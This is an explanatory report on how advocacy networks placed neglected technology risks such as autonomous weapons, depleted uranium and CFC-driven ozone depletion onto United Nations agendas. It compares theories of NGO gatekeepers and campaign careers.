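# How civil society has moved neglected technology risks onto United Nations agendas

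## What does it mean to get a technology risk onto a United Nations agenda?

Civil society organisations (groups that are neither governments nor businesses) have several times helped persuade governments to write international rules for a technology that was doing harm or seemed about to. Such rules now cover chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, laser weapons designed to blind, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) since 2013 but have not yet agreed a treaty. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2025 and 2026, the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also reached the UN. Most of these efforts had the support of an advocacy network, made up of organisations and individuals in several countries who shared information and pressed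 for the same policy change.

Each UN body sets its own agenda, and a place on one can mean anything from a few lines in a speech to the drafting of a treaty. Campaigners usually want a mandate, which is a formal decision that a body will do something about the issue. In this report, a neglected risk is a recognised harm or danger that no intergovernmental body (one whose members are states) has a mandate to address.

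Under that definition, a risk can be famous and still neglected, and it can stop being neglected years before anyone regulates it. Autonomous weapons stopped being neglected in 2013, when one body agreed to hold talks about them. Landmines fit the definition less neatly because states had already agreed some restrictions on them in 1980, over a decade before campaigners organised for a ban. Mines therefore had a forum, but the lasting harm they did to civilians got little attention there.

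### Four steps, four decisions

An issue usually advances in four steps. First, somebody mentions it in speeches. Then a body adopts a discussion mandate, a formal decision to study or debate it. Next, states agree on a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to draft an international instrument, such as a treaty, protocol or declaration. Finally, they adopt the finished text.

A speaker can raise a subject without anyone else's agreement, even in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum with strict procedures. Under its rules of procedure (2022), any member may raise any subject at a plenary meeting, but the members decide together whether and when to consider adding an urgent item to the agenda. People outside government can also give speeches. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addressed a Security Council debate on conflict and rapid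 technological change in November 2026 (*ICRC president*, 2026). Such an appeal can draw attention at a very high level, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

Discussion mandates vary considerably in ambition. The longest recent series comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in 2013 the CCW's members asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" that lethal autonomous weapons raised. In 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they instructed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the full decision, which was acceptable because it told the group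 to work "without prejudging its nature". Diplomats could therefore spend three years drafting treaty-like text while every government remained free to refuse a treaty. The decision expressed a preference for finishing before the end of 2025, but the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

The CCW's next decision shows that the line between discussing and negotiating can blur. In November 2026 its members failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. Instead, they gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments will be drafting text, as they would under a negotiating mandate, but they have not agreed that it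 will become law. The decision seems to fall between discussion and negotiation. The Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference and the campaigners there disagreed about how valuable it was.

Even after a treaty is adopted, it binds only the states that join it, and they join at different rates. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counted 126 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in July 2023. Of its five protocols, the one on blinding lasers had 109 parties and the one on unexploded munitions had 97.

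Most issues stop early, though it is hard to know how many never get past speeches, because a speech that leads to nothing leaves little trace and histories of campaigns tend to follow the ones that made progress. Later stages are better documented, and they show that a topic can stay on a formal agenda for nearly thirty years without leading to an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament, the world's designated disarmament negotiating forum, has worked from the same seven agenda items since 1997, according to UNODA, including an arms race in outer space and new types of weapons of mass destruction. It has produced no agreement since the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996. *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* describes a body that could not agree on a programme of work. The members referred to a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations in a decision of March 2022, which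 appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

### Who decides, and whom it binds

Six bodies matter most for technology risks.

| Body | Who sits in it | How it decides | Whom its output binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN member states | Majority vote, or agreement without a vote | On disarmament, nobody: its resolutions are recommendations |
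| Security Council | Five permanent members and ten that the Assembly elects for two years | Nine votes in favour and, on matters of substance, no veto from a permanent member | All UN members, when it chooses to take a binding decision |
| Human Rights Council | 47 states that the Assembly elects for three years | Majority vote, or agreement without a vote | Nobody |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | Consensus | Nobody, until states join a treaty it has drafted |
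| CCW meetings | 128 states parties | Consensus | States that accept the protocol in question |
| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | All 193 member states, in its Environment Assembly; 58 elected states until 2013 | Usually consensus, though its rules allow votes | Nobody, until states join a treaty negotiated under it |

Consensus here means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In practice, this gives each participating state a veto, and much of what happened later depended on which states were willing to use it.

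The First Committee is where the General Assembly handles disarmament and international security. Its annual session moves from a general debate to thematic discussions and then to action on draft resolutions. It takes roughly 50 resolutions or decisions a year, according to EUNPDC's *Central components of the UN Disarmament Machinery*, a course from a European network of non-proliferation institutes. Each text then goes to the full Assembly for a second vote. Since the same states sit in both rooms, the second result rarely surprises anyone. One 2025 resolution, on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, passed by 171 votes to 3 with 3 abstentions in the committee and by 173 to 3 with 3 abstentions in the Assembly, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament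 programme of a women's peace organisation, and it keeps some of the most detailed public records of these meetings.)

These resolutions do not bind member states, though UN News (2018) credits them with setting standards and keeping governments talking. The Assembly also cannot give orders to a separate treaty body. For example, a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons only "calls upon" the CCW's members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), the civil society coalition that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons.

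The General Assembly can create expert groups and working groups, and convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, all by a vote that no single state can block. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, and they include the states with the most at stake in new military technology. The Human Rights Council cannot bind anyone, but it can appoint an independent expert to investigate a problem and report back, which makes it a relatively easy place to get a first mandate for discussion.

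The Conference on Disarmament and the CCW are UN bodies only in a loose sense. The Conference sets its own rules and agenda, but the UN funds and staffs it. NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, calls this arrangement a "special relationship". The CCW belongs to the states that have joined it, and the UN Secretary-General convenes their meetings.

The design of the CCW matters because states have discussed blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons under it. The convention contains general provisions, such as how to join and how to add to it. Its protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that a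 state that joins must accept at least two protocols. Article 8 allows any party to propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. States therefore don't have to build a treaty from nothing when a new weapon appears, but they do have to agree unanimously. The parties decide what their expert group may work on at annual meetings and at a larger review conference every five years.

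UNEP deals with environmental harm, and weapons are largely outside its remit. It is important because it brings scientists and governments together and hosts treaty negotiations, as it did for the ozone layer.

### What civil society may do in the room

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) cannot vote in any of these bodies or table draft resolutions or treaty texts. What they can do varies from one body to another.

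The most detailed rules come from the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN organ of 54 states that handles development and social questions. In ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), governments deliberately distinguished participation, which is for states and certain international agencies, from consultation. Accredited NGOs may observe public meetings, and may speak if the Council approves. Those with broad "general" status may circulate written statements of up to 2,000 words, while those with narrower "special" status are limited to 500 words for statements to the Council. Member states grant this accreditation and can suspend or withdraw it.

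The same rules contain one exception to the ban on NGOs initiating business. An NGO with general status may propose an agenda item to one of the Economic and Social Council's commissions, provided it gives 63 days' notice and two-thirds of the states voting agree. This is the closest an NGO comes to formal power over a UN agenda, and it applies only within the Council's system, which does not negotiate about weapons. The Human Rights Council borrowed the Economic and Social Council's arrangements for attending and speaking.

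NGOs have less secure access to the disarmament bodies. The First Committee sets aside time each year for NGO statements, and the CCW admits NGOs as observers. The rules of the Conference on Disarmament provide only for the secretariat to keep letters from NGOs, circulate a list of the letters and show them to any delegation that asks. According to Reaching Critical Will, when members considered wider access in 2015, South Korea urged caution on the ground that the Conference handles sensitive security issues.

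Observers can also lose access in the middle of a meeting, because their place depends on rules of procedure that the members must first adopt by consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with an obvious interest in the dispute, describes a CCW session at which Russia blocked the adoption of those rules. States carried on informally, and the public livestream stopped before the substantive discussion began.

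Much of the useful work happens outside the formal session. Campaigners brief diplomats, particularly those from small missions with nobody to spare for the subject, and offer draft wording that a sympathetic government can put forward as its own. Sometimes they join a government's delegation. The Conference on Disarmament's rules let a state include whatever "advisers, and experts" it requires, and other UN meetings are similarly flexible. An NGO specialist on a national delegation can enter rooms that are closed to observers, but only on the government's terms. All of these routes require at least one willing state. A small group may also need the backing of a gatekeeper, a well-connected organisation whose decision to adopt or ignore an issue strongly affects whether others take it up.

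### Campaigners, scientists and the Red Cross

Campaigning organisations exist to change policy, and they can openly name the governments obstructing it. Scientific networks contribute evidence that a danger is real and some idea of its size. The UN's consultation rules give them no separate status. For example, the University of Geneva appeared in the same list of participants as Stop Killer Robots at the CCW's November 2025 meeting. Scientists more often take part by invitation, either to advise a national delegation or to write a study requested by a UN body. Their influence then depends heavily on whether governments want to know the answer.

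The ICRC belongs in neither group. Private citizens founded it in 1863 as an association under Swiss law and still run it, which would make it an NGO. Its governing assembly has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss, who choose their own successors. But the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, give it specific tasks in wartime, including protecting victims and working for the faithful application of the laws of war. In *Tools to do the job*, Debuf (2016) concludes that it is a hybrid whose legal status is equivalent to that of an international organisation. Debuf wrote as an ICRC legal adviser and may be partial, but states have treated the ICRC in line with this conclusion. It had signed status agreements, which are treaties, with 95 states by 2015.

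The ICRC initially had the same consultative status at the UN as NGOs. *The ICRC is granted observer status at the United Nations* (1990) records that the General Assembly made it an observer in its own right in October 1990, through a resolution that 138 states sponsored and that passed without a vote. The practical difference is visible in the working papers for the November 2025 CCW meeting, a one-day session with no general debate, where participants had to make their case in writing. The official list contains nineteen papers, with eighteen from governments (one submitted jointly with the European Union), one from the ICRC and none from NGOs.

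The ICRC still has no vote. A year later, when the CCW's members declined to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) could only say that it "regrets" the outcome and repeat its call for negotiations.

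## Why do some risks win campaigners while others are ignored?

Campaigners choose their causes before they approach any government, and they pass over many serious problems. Research on how they choose grew out of two works from 1998, which deal mainly with causes that someone had already taken up.

*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) argues that a cause does best when it involves direct harm to vulnerable people and fits into a simple message. The book describes activists who work together across national borders, from the anti-slavery movement to human rights campaigns in Latin America. Shared values hold these networks together, and members often press for changes that bring them no obvious benefit. Many of their campaigns follow what Keck and Sikkink call the boomerang pattern. When a government refuses to listen to groups in its own country, those groups alert allies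 abroad, who lobby their own governments, and sometimes an international organisation, to put pressure on the first government. Activists publicise the problem, link it to money, trade or prestige so that more powerful players take an interest, and remind governments of principles they have already endorsed.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a three-stage life cycle for norms, which are shared standards of proper behaviour. A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", usually committed individuals or small groups, call attention to an issue and try to persuade a critical mass of states. If they succeed, a "norm cascade" follows, in which other states adopt the standard quickly, often out of concern for their reputation. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop arguing about it. Different motives drive each stage, so an argument that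 persuades the first few governments may not persuade the rest.

A norm entrepreneur can also fail much earlier, because other campaigners decline to help.

### Gatekeepers

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied those early failures. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigns since the early 1990s had won bans on several weapons while at least as many comparable weapons had attracted no serious campaign. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which were covered by international norms, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, for which nobody was seriously considering a norm. She attributed the difference to the best-connected organisations in the network, which had taken up the first pair but not the second. Their decisions mattered more than the efforts of norm entrepreneurs or the attitudes of states,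 and having a network around an issue was not enough.

The argument extends earlier work by Clifford Bob, who found that a few human rights organisations held most of the staff, money, credibility and political access in their field. Carpenter studied humanitarian disarmament, which is arms control that aims to prevent human suffering rather than to balance military power. She named the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, a large international NGO, as the two gatekeepers in that field. In a November 2012 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, she called their presence or absence "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. Smaller groups tend to join a campaign only after one of the two commits to it.

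Researchers often measure how well connected an organisation is by counting links between websites, treating each link as a rough sign of recognition. An organisation that many others link to has high in-degree centrality, and Carpenter calls it a hub. Betweenness centrality measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. An organisation with a high score is a broker. It may be fairly small, but it connects groups that would otherwise have little contact.

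To find out how gatekeepers choose issues, Carpenter's team studied the human security network, a loose collection of NGOs, UN agencies, governments and think tanks concerned with human well-being. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team combined surveys, analysis of advocacy websites and focus groups with practitioners. The surveys and websites showed that the network counted child soldiers, poverty and women's rights among its concerns, but not gang violence, traffic accidents or care of the elderly.

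When practitioners in the focus groups talked in general terms about why issues succeed, they stressed what donors, governments and the media cared about. But when they discussed particular neglected issues, they said that some seemed too controversial or too difficult to measure, and that others conflicted with causes the network already championed. In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) sorted the answers into five groups: the qualities of the person promoting the issue, the qualities of the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. Practitioners relied far more consistently on the last two when they judged specific issues.

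An advocate with a new cause must show that the problem is serious, but the problem must also suit the mandate of at least one established organisation, lend itself to a coalition and not undercut anyone else's work. In a 2014 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter added that leading NGOs prefer problems for which they can combine personal testimony with statistics and clearly trace the harm to its cause. Issues that span several fields often have difficulty attracting campaigners, even though more groups might seem to have a reason to care about them.

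In her 2014 book, *"Lost" Causes*, Carpenter tested these ideas on three campaigns that began with little support. She explained on Duck of Minerva that one sought compensation for civilians harmed in lawful military operations, another a ban on infant male circumcision, and the third a ban on autonomous weapons. The book's main claim, according to E-International Relations' *Review*, is that campaigners do not hold equal power. The Observer's *Researcher explores relative prominence global policy issues* (2015) reported a 2015 talk in which Carpenter made the same point, drawing on the coding of 18 advocacy networks.

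The focus groups are good evidence of how insiders talk about new causes, but weaker evidence of why organisations turn them down, since people can give respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. The link counts leave it unclear whether an organisation shapes the agenda because it is central, or became central by backing causes that were going to succeed anyway.

### Careers, contacts and spare capacity

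Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, agree that some NGOs matter more than others but doubt that two of them control the agenda. They studied six campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, and autonomous weapons. For each campaign, they mapped the links between the websites of its officially listed partner organisations. They then interviewed people at the most central organisations about whom they considered important, and traced individual careers through public LinkedIn and Facebook profiles.

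The same organisations kept appearing in these campaigns, and having worked together before seems to have mattered more than knowing about the weapon. The steering group that formed against cluster munitions in 2003 consisted of the landmine campaign's steering committee plus the Dutch peace group PAX. Several NGOs that became central to disarmament, including Amnesty International and Oxfam, had done little work on security before they joined the landmine campaign.

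Some of the same people also worked on successive campaigns. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call them "issue-professionals", specialists who take their skills and contacts from one employer to the next. Richard Moyes worked on landmines and cluster munitions, and by 2009 was writing about the harm that explosive weapons do in towns. He found little interest in the subject at the NGO that employed him. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the cluster munition campaign, founded a small organisation called Article 36, which later coordinated a new international network on explosive weapons. Nash said they could not see an existing organisation that would let them work on whichever weapons needed attention.

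The nuclear campaign shows what experienced campaigners bring from one campaign to another. Physicians launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007 with fairly traditional anti-war slogans. In 2010 the campaign reframed nuclear weapons as a humanitarian crisis. The treaty on cluster munitions had come into force that August, and its campaigners were moving to the nuclear campaign. After a reorganisation in 2012, the new members of the steering committee had higher centrality scores, a measure of how well connected they were, than two of the organisations behind the original campaign.

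Campaigners' spare capacity may also explain when campaigns begin. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch tried to build a small arms campaign around the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, but campaigners were busy with landmines, and a global network formed only in October 1998, after states had signed the landmine treaty. Similarly, the coalition against cluster bombs formed several years after NATO used them in Kosovo.

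Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also use Carpenter's own finding that in 2009 depleted uranium, blinding lasers, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons had no visible place on the humanitarian disarmament agenda. They say that campaigns on all four began within a few years, without any dramatic event to prompt them. That fits explosive weapons and autonomous weapons, but Carpenter dates the lobbying against depleted uranium to 2003, and states had banned blinding lasers in the 1990s.

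If careers and competition decide which issues get campaigns, the cause may suffer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe several "campaign pathologies". Organisations rush to launch to control how others treat an issue, sometimes before they have funding or any government's support. Campaigns overlap and compete for the same funders. Campaigners also reuse methods that suit their skills but not necessarily the problem. In 2017 a coordinator of the explosive weapons network complained that three parallel campaigns were spreading funding and attention thin, and the coordinator of the autonomous weapons campaign said its funding was falling.

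Some members had also joined mostly in name. On the Reaching Critical Will website in June 2017, "nuclear ban negotiations" appeared 228 times and "killer robots" 28 times, even though its parent organisation sat on the steering committee of the autonomous weapons campaign. Part of that gap must reflect timing, since states were negotiating a nuclear ban treaty that summer. They adopted it in July, so at least one campaign succeeded despite the overlap.

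The study has two weaknesses. First, all six campaigns it covers got started, so it cannot show what kept other causes from getting that far. Carpenter, by contrast, deliberately included weapons without a serious campaign. Second, a career record can show that somebody changed jobs to keep working on an issue, but not why, since either ambition or conviction could explain the move.

The two theories predict different things. If Carpenter is right, a cause should stay small until a gatekeeper adopts it and then grow quickly. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right, smaller groups will often move first, and large ones will follow for fear of losing influence over the issue. Under their theory, new campaigns should appear when experienced people become available, whether or not governments are ready, and should make familiar demands. A gatekeeper's refusal should also matter less, because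 well-connected people can change employers or set up their own organisation.

### Autonomous weapons, from the first warnings to April 2013

Some scholars had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2004. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no advocacy experience, began urging states to negotiate a code of conduct. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They approached the large disarmament NGOs for support, as Bob's theory would suggest. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC declined, and one objection was that the subject was "too science-fiction". Moyes had expressed interest in 2008 but could not persuade his employer. According to Carpenter, no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda in spring 2011.

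The subject then moved quickly:

- **September 2011:** Jakob Kellenberger, president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies and the laws of war.
- **October 2011:** The subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch.
- **March 2012:** Article 36 publicly called for a ban, the first NGO to do so.
- **November 2012:** Seven NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban.
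- **April 2013:** The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London.

Carpenter attributes this to gatekeepers. In her account, academics warned for years without success, until Kellenberger's speech made the subject respectable and Human Rights Watch's report brought in everyone else. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, in which she introduces her book, records that nine well-known organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report, and that 29 groups had signed up by mid-May 2013. On the day the report came out, she had predicted on Duck of Minerva that the issue would now move to the centre of the humanitarian disarmament agenda. She thought the form of the commitment also mattered, since a full report takes more thought and money than a press release. The report separated autonomous weapons from drones, which people had often confused, and concentrated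 on the protection of civilians, the argument most likely to reach military lawyers.

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account, by contrast, Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action. He noted that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons and suggested that they might reduce civilian casualties. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, told them that the planning memo went round Human Rights Watch "for about a year with no particular urgency". They think Human Rights Watch acted because Article 36 had moved first and Human Rights Watch wanted to shape the issue before others did.

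They also think the NGOs changed the demand to suit themselves. Regulation would have meant technical arguments about sensors, programming and degrees of autonomy, where the roboticists were the experts. The coalition instead sought a preventive ban, one agreed before the technology is in general use. Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns knew how to argue for that. Seven of the eight organisations on the first steering committee had close links to the landmine campaign, including Article 36 through its leaders. According to Wareham, the NGOs invited Sharkey after they had decided to launch.

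Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say that the roboticists' committee wanted regulation, but Carpenter says it called for a ban that the NGOs ignored. If Carpenter is right, the professional campaigners took over the academics' demand rather than replacing it. The committee still calls itself a co-founder of the campaign, as Asaro (2025) told a UN meeting.

The dates do not settle the matter either. Human Rights Watch's memo came a month after the ICRC speech and five months before Article 36's announcement, so the organisation was considering the subject before a rival claimed it. If the memo really circulated without urgency for a year, Article 36's call did not prompt an immediate rush. Spare capacity does not fully explain the choice, because two other weapons campaigns were already competing for the same people.

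The evidence fits a combination of the two theories. A small group with good contacts made the first public demand, and the cause became a large campaign only once Human Rights Watch committed to it. Carpenter's *Networks in Arms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), which she wrote six months before the report, had already pointed to the importance of the personal ties that Article 36's staff had with Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and UN agencies. Her view is therefore closer to her critics' than the 2019 paper suggests, though they still disagree about who was leading whom. The campaign launched without a government sponsor, a weakness that shaped the later diplomacy.

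### Depleted uranium and incendiary weapons

Neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch had made depleted uranium a priority by 2014, when Carpenter reviewed the campaign against it on Duck of Minerva. It should have been an easier cause, since armies had already used it. Depleted uranium is a dense by-product of uranium enrichment used in armour-piercing ammunition, and veterans, doctors and civil society groups had worried about its dust since the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition had lobbied for a ban since 2003, and First Committee resolutions had addressed the subject since 2007.

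Her explanation follows the focus groups closely. The issue falls between health, the environment and arms control. There was plenty of testimony about cancers and birth defects, but few large epidemiological studies. Doug Weir, who coordinated the coalition, told her that the main question was how much civilians were being exposed. The campaign's members also had closer ties to anti-nuclear and environmental groups than to the organisations that had worked on landmines. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that newly founded advocacy organisations are more often niche groups than generalists, so this kind of isolation may be getting more common.

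The gatekeepers may have judged the evidence correctly. In the comments under Carpenter's post, a chemist who had worked with related elements argued that campaigners exaggerated the radiation hazard and that the main danger was ordinary heavy-metal poisoning. Weir replied that the UN's environment, health and atomic energy agencies all wanted contaminated sites dealt with, and that nobody had properly measured civilian exposure. When nobody funds the necessary research, outsiders can struggle to tell a weak cause from a neglected one.

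The campaign did recover some ground, and both theories help explain how. Norwegian funding from 2009 paid for better research and for travel to UN meetings, where campaigners learned the procedures and made contacts. PAX, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (the parent of Reaching Critical Will) began to publish on the subject. These groups were brokers rather than hubs, and Weir said that PAX's contacts had made a big difference. The coalition also began to speak of "toxic remnants of war", a framing that echoed the existing rules on explosives left behind after fighting. Carpenter thought this made adoption by a gatekeeper more likely. But over a decade of campaigning by smaller groups had not drawn in Human Rights Watch, which is hard to explain if large NGOs join mainly to avoid losing control of an issue.

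Incendiary weapons do not fit the gatekeeper theory well. States have restricted them since 1980 through a CCW protocol, so the issue already had a forum. It also had a gatekeeper in Human Rights Watch, which was working on incendiaries by 2012. That work focused on civilians, which Carpenter, replying to a reader on Duck of Minerva, attributed partly to the organisation's mandate and culture. Two years later she still listed incendiaries among the issues that had gained prominence only to "a more limited degree". One case with so little research behind it cannot overturn a theory, but it suggests that a gatekeeper's interest is not always enough to make an issue prominent. Human Rights Watch gave autonomous weapons a major report and helped build a coalition around them within days, and other organisations may respond to that level of commitment rather than to interest alone.

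## How did ozone depletion reach the United Nations?

Ozone depletion reached a UN agenda in the 1970s without a large coalition or a gatekeeper like Human Rights Watch. Two chemists identified the danger, and one American environmental group took it to regulators and then to court. The United States government put most of the pressure on other governments, although it was divided on the subject until a few months before the treaty.

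### Two chemists and a press conference

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and later, in much larger amounts, as propellants in spray cans. They do not burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. In January 1972 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard at a meeting that James Lovelock had detected one of these gases in the air of both hemispheres. Rowland wondered what would happen to the gas. Mario Molina joined his laboratory in 1973 and chose that question from several possible projects.

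Rowland and Molina (2001), in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, describe how they worked out the answer. A gas usually leaves the atmosphere because sunlight breaks it up, rain dissolves it or something oxidises it. None of this happens to CFCs in the lower atmosphere. They drift upwards for decades until they reach the middle of the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

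Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). A loose oxygen atom then pulls that oxygen away, freeing the chlorine to react with more ozone. Because the chlorine is not used up, a few parts per billion can destroy a far larger quantity of ozone. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would last about 50 and 100 years on average in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

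Molina and Rowland's paper came out in *Nature* in June 1974 and, Rowland (1987) recalled, passed "almost unnoticed". According to UNEP, the American Chemical Society organised a press conference that September, where the two men called for a complete ban on further CFC releases. They had brought five copies of a 150-page technical report to the society's meeting, and about 250 more went out over the next few weeks. Molina later said they had sought press coverage because it was the way to reach regulators and nobody else was going to do it.

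Colleagues shunned Rowland for speaking out, and almost no university chemistry department invited him to give a talk for nearly a decade, according to Brooks (2012) in the *New Statesman*. He and Molina also publicised a problem with their own theory, reporting in 1976 that chlorine nitrate, a compound they had dismissed, might matter after all. The National Academy of Sciences delayed its assessment by about six months while scientists redid the calculations.

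### Spray cans

Within weeks of the press conference, on 20 November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC propellants. The Commission refused by three votes to two in July 1975, preferring to wait for the Academy's findings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. He thinks they did so because they could easily picture skin cancer and because giving up spray cans was no great hardship. In June 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

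The Academy confirmed the hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Commission nevertheless granted the NRDC's petition and, together with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration, announced a phase-out. The EPA banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and their production fell by nearly 95%. An NRDC leaflet credits its petition for the ban, but according to the Commission, the agencies said they were responding to the Academy's report. The petition put a formal request before the regulators, but they granted it only after the Academy had confirmed the science.

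The ban ended the largest American use of CFCs, about two-thirds of the total, but did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foams or solvents. Canada and the Scandinavian countries passed similar bans, while most other countries did not. By the mid-1980s, CFC production was back at its 1974 peak, according to NRDC's *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate*.

### Eight years from research plan to convention

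UNEP's Governing Council first discussed ozone in 1976. In March 1977 UNEP brought experts to Washington, where representatives of 32 countries adopted a 21-point research plan, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. The meeting's full title, given in UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), shows that non-governmental organisations could also nominate experts. The research plan covered monitoring, the effects on health and ecosystems, and ways to estimate what controls would cost. The meeting did not discuss controls on emissions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977), so the plan amounted to a cautious mandate for discussion.

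In May 1977 the Governing Council also set up a committee to coordinate the research. Eleven states attended the committee's November 1979 meeting in Paris, along with UN agencies, an international scientific union and the Chemical Manufacturers Association. UNEP's list of participants includes no environmental group.

The negotiating mandate came in 1981, when the Governing Council set up a working group to draft a "global framework convention for the protection of the ozone layer". The group was to meet first in Stockholm in January 1982, at Sweden's invitation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981). The timing is surprising, because American interest was at its lowest. Ronald Reagan had become president that year promising less regulation. In 1982 members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known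 what they had since learned. More complex models had made the forecasts less certain, and some predicted more ozone at lower altitudes. The Academy's 1982 report had "ozone reduction" in its title, but its 1984 report referred only to "changes".

The United States changed its position in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols. This would have cost Americans almost nothing because the United States had already banned them. The European Community refused. Its producers had overtaken the Americans, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC makers. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required no CFC cuts. States agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information, according to a Turkish government summary, *Vienna Convention*.

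### A lawsuit and a hole

By then the NRDC had gone to court. In 1980, under President Carter, the EPA had formally found that CFC emissions were a growing threat to health and the environment. The NRDC's lawyers argued that under the Clean Air Act this finding obliged the agency to regulate the remaining uses. One of them, David Doniger, explained in BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer* that they waited to sue while Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, was in charge because they feared how she would respond. She resigned in 1983, and they sued in November 1984.

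The EPA offered to negotiate. In NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, Doniger attributes this to a few career officials who were alarmed about ozone and wanted to act. The settlement, which a judge approved in May 1986, gave the agency a timetable for reviewing the science and deciding about controls, but did not oblige it to regulate. However, *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, by the State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy (1987), advised that a decision to do nothing would probably not survive in court, given the existing record of the risk. The EPA had to make its final decision by August 1988. If the treaty talks failed, American companies might therefore face cuts that their foreign competitors escaped, which gave even people who disliked regulation a reason to want a treaty.

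In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements showing that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since 1957. They had doubted their instruments at first, partly because a NASA satellite had apparently detected nothing unusual. NASA's software had set aside the very low readings as possible errors. When scientists re-examined those readings, they found a loss over an area larger than the United States.

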